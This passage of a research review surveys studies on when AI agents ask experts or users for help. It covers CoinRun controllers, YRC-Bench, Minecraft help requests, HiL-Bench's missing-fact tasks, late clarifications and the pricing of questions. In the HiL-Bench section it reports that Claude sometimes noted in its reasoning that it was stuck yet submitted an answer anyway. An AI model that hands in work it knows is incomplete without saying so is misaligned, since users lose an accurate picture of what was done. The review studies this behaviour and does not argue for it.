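To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers to choose at each step whether the agent or the expert acted. Both controllers beat every rule and even the expert playing alone, but they had trained directly on the moved-coin levels, an advantage no real deployment would offer. The controller that saw the screen asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that saw only the agent's internal features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, because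 it had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all, since the agent could succeed during its training by running right.

This is a serious problem for local generalization. Suppose two screens differ only in whether a coin is present, and they are 0.01 apart in the agent's features. If copying the action from one screen to the other is certain to lose the level, the constant L must be at least 100. If the two screens have identical features, no value of L works. The experiment meets two of the other assumptions, since the expert's policy is fixed and it answers before the agent moves. Errors are not permanent, because each level starts fresh.

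### Nineteen environments and no best rule

Much the same group then tested whether any rule for asking for help works across environments. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid mazes, 11 video games including CoinRun, and five simulated robot-arm tasks. A journal published the study later that year as *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

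When an agent asks for help, the benchmark subtracts a penalty for each step the expert takes. The penalty is a fraction α of the expert's average reward per step when it plays alone. If the expert earns 10 points in 200 steps and α is 0.4, the penalty is 0.02 per step, so a level the expert plays from start to finish earns 6 points after penalties. The benchmark scores each method over a range of α values, up to the one at which letting the expert play every step earns about zero.

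The agent has no access to the expert before the test, so the designers have to choose its threshold without the expert. Danesh and colleagues do this by simulating the test on the training tasks. A weaker copy of the agent, trained on only a few tasks, stands in for the agent, and the real agent stands in for the expert.

No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and random asking beat more elaborate rules in several. Rules based on logits did clearly better than Deep SVDD in 10 environments, although Deep SVDD had done better in the earlier CoinRun study. The advantage of raw observations did carry over. Controllers trained on the test conditions did better in 15 environments when given the raw observations than when given only the agent's internal features.

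Danesh and colleagues also tested which part of the methods was at fault. Choosing the threshold with full knowledge of the test conditions helped little in most environments, though it helped in CoinRun. Replacing the simple rules with a neural controller trained on the test conditions led to large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. Comparing one number with a threshold therefore seems too crude a way to decide when to ask. The threshold result somewhat favors the rehearsal method, because Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they could not build a suitable weakened agent. The rehearsal method also requires knowing in advance how badly the agent will do in the test.

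The benchmark's experts have fixed policies and answer immediately, and its environments reset. Like the CoinRun study, it doesn't test the half of the theory in which the agent learns from the mentor's answers and so asks less and less often. The benchmark's agents learn nothing from the expert, and an agent with a fixed threshold keeps asking at about the same rate while conditions stay the same.

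### Asking a person after four failures

In *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, Wang, He and Lu (2026) let an agent in the building game Minecraft ask real people for help. A language model splits a task such as "craft a stone pickaxe" into smaller ones, and a second model carries them out from the screen image. An attempt fails if it takes too many steps. After more than three failures, a third model questions a human expert and turns the answers into a new plan. The researchers trained this third model by reinforcement learning on general-knowledge questions, with no Minecraft data. It learned how to question the expert, but a hand-written rule decided when to do so.

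Ten experienced players each took part in one trial of all 15 tasks.

| Task difficulty | Help available | Success | Human time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | none | 64% | 0 s |
| Medium | expert reads the agent's log | 86% | 81 s |
| Medium | trained model questions the expert | 96% | 33 s |
| Hard | none | 10% | 0 s |
| Hard | expert reads the agent's log | 68% | 310 s |
| Hard | trained model questions the expert | 82% | 79 s |

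On hard tasks, each additional success took about 110 seconds of the expert's time with the trained model and about nine minutes with the raw log. The time an expert spends on a question can therefore depend on how well the agent asks it, but all queries have equal weight in the theorems.

Wang and colleagues also varied the limit on how many times the agent could fail before asking. For the stone pickaxe, raising the limit from one to three cut the human share of the total time from nearly 30% to 10%. Above three, the success rate fell sharply, which they attribute to the agent getting into states it could not escape by itself. For a wooden sword, an easier task, success stayed at 100% up to a limit of five. They chose three after these trials, which used the same kind of tasks as the main comparison, so the main results may be slightly optimistic.

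A rule that waits for four failures cannot prevent the first mistake. If each failed attempt had a 1% chance of doing permanent harm, the agent would cause such harm before its first question in about 4% of runs. The rule is acceptable in Minecraft because each trial starts in a new world. The theorems also assume a mentor with one policy who chooses the agent's next action, whereas here ten players, who do not share one policy, gave advice in words. The agent does not use any distance between states.

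### Missed and needless questions

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) measures both ways an agent can ask badly. It uses 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks, and people removed or obscured an average of 3.8 necessary facts in each. One task, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without saying how short a quick stop is. The agent can question a simulated person, a frozen language model that reveals a fact only if a question targets it. The agent fails the task if even one of these facts is still missing.

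Success below means success within three attempts. A "needless" question is one that matches none of the planted gaps. This definition may be a little harsh, since it includes sensible questions about anything else.

| Model and task type | Success with all facts | Success if it must ask | Gaps missed | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 39% | 46% |
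| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 41% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 77% | 46% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86% | 5% | 86% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 65% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 64% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 73% | 48% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67% | 2% | 77% | 44% |

The models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. Even the best result in the table is poor, because an agent that finds each gap with a probability of 61% finds all of them in only about 15% of attempts, if the gaps are independent.

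Noticing a gap and asking about it were separate skills. In 45% of one class of Claude's failures, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. Claude also found most gaps only after starting work. When it could read a database task but not explore the database, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. An agent like this has to act before it knows what to ask, which is harmless when it is exploring a database but can be harmful in an operation.

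Trinh and colleagues then trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each question that hit a gap, lost 0.1 for each needless or repeated one, and earned a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. Under the per-question rewards, asking raises the expected score when a question has more than a 25% chance of hitting a gap. After 120 training tasks, the model missed fewer gaps, asked fewer needless questions and solved more of the 30 held-out tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions in programming tasks, and vice versa.

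The simulated person fits the theorems' assumptions that the mentor is fixed and answers promptly. The assumption about distance fails, but in a different way than it does in CoinRun. A request with a missing fact can look almost exactly like thousands of complete requests, so an agent that asks only in unfamiliar states might never ask about it. Errors become final only when the agent submits its work, and they make it fail only that task.

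### Answers that arrive too late

In the theorems, the agent asks before it acts, so an answer is never late. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of delay by removing one piece of information from a task and supplying it after the agent had completed a set fraction of its usual number of actions. The study covered 84 task variants and more than 6,000 runs. The table gives the chance of success within three attempts on one benchmark of short tasks in which the agent uses software tools.

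| When the information arrives | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| After 10% of actions | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

These tasks take between 6 and 20 actions, so 10% means the first or second action. By 30%, learning the goal had lost about three-quarters of its value. Learning the data source after 90% of the actions was worse than never learning it. In the code-repair tasks, however, learning a missing constraint still helped at 90%, with success of 0.68 compared with 0.56 without it, so Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none is too strong. Some of these averages also come from small groups, with as few as five combinations of model and task.

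In 300 further sessions, the models could ask at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These sessions used office tasks from a different benchmark, so the timing is only roughly comparable with the table.

The study drops the assumption that answers arrive in time, and it comes closer than the others to testing permanent errors, because the agent's earlier actions are not undone when the answer comes. Its simulated user always supplies the same correct information. Gulati and colleagues cite Plaut and colleagues as proving that agents must keep asking at a linear rate or risk catastrophe. That is true if the mentor can follow any policy, but not if the mentor's policy comes from a learnable class.

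### What a question is worth

In the theorems, the designers decide how to trade questions against risk. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026), the model decides. Seven open-weight models each answered 2,291 multiple-choice questions and could give up points to use an expert's answer instead of their own. A correct answer earns 1 point, whether it comes from the model or the expert. If the expert is right 80% of the time and asking deducts 0.2 points, asking earns 0.6 points on average, so a model should ask only if its own chance of being right is below 60%.

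The models had the information they needed. You and colleagues measured each model's confidence separately and corrected it, so that it matched the model's actual accuracy to within 2 to 6 percentage points on average. All seven models asked more often when they were less confident. But they responded badly to everything else:

- With free help, raising the expert's accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased asking by 42 to 72 percentage points. The actual changes ranged from a fall of 4.3 points to a rise of 5.6.
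- Four models asked 12 to 14 points more often when the price of waiting for the expert rose from 0 to 0.1, although a higher price should reduce asking.
- At a waiting price of 1.5, a correct expert answer earns at most −0.5 and a wrong answer of the model's own earns 0, so asking always loses. The models still asked on 21% to 94% of questions.

You et al. tested seven models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, with reasoning mode turned off. In a wider comparison of 46 models, including some from the GPT-6 family, 16 asked on more than half the questions even when the penalty for asking always made it the worse choice.

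The penalty for asking had just as little effect on the models in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026), which decided whether a robot should act or ask a person one question. Asking was the better choice up to a penalty of about 5.3. At penalties from 1 to 10, one model asked in all 350 episodes. Another asked in only 19% to 29% of episodes and lost about 5 points per episode when the penalty was lowest.

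You et al. fine-tuned three models in three ways and cut their regret on the multiple-choice questions, measured against the best choice for each question, from 0.10–0.13 points per question to 0.02–0.04. Over 10,000 questions, total regret falls from at least 1,000 points to between 160 and 410. Regret still grows linearly with the number of questions, because the models learn nothing more once training ends. The trained models were also less consistent. Given three offers with the same expected value, they made different choices in 11% to 31% of cases, compared with 5% to 10% before training. One of them did worse than before at prices above those it had seen in training.

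In a separate test, eight models could answer trivia questions themselves or call a larger model. A simple external program that compared the model's confidence with the penalty for asking earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. Replacing the confidence on each question with the model's average accuracy worked equally well, so nearly all of the gain came from taking the penalty into account. Average accuracy is enough for trivia, where a wrong answer loses at most one point. In surgery, a rule based on average accuracy would treat every patient the same way at a given penalty, including the rare one for whom the robot's usual action is fatal.
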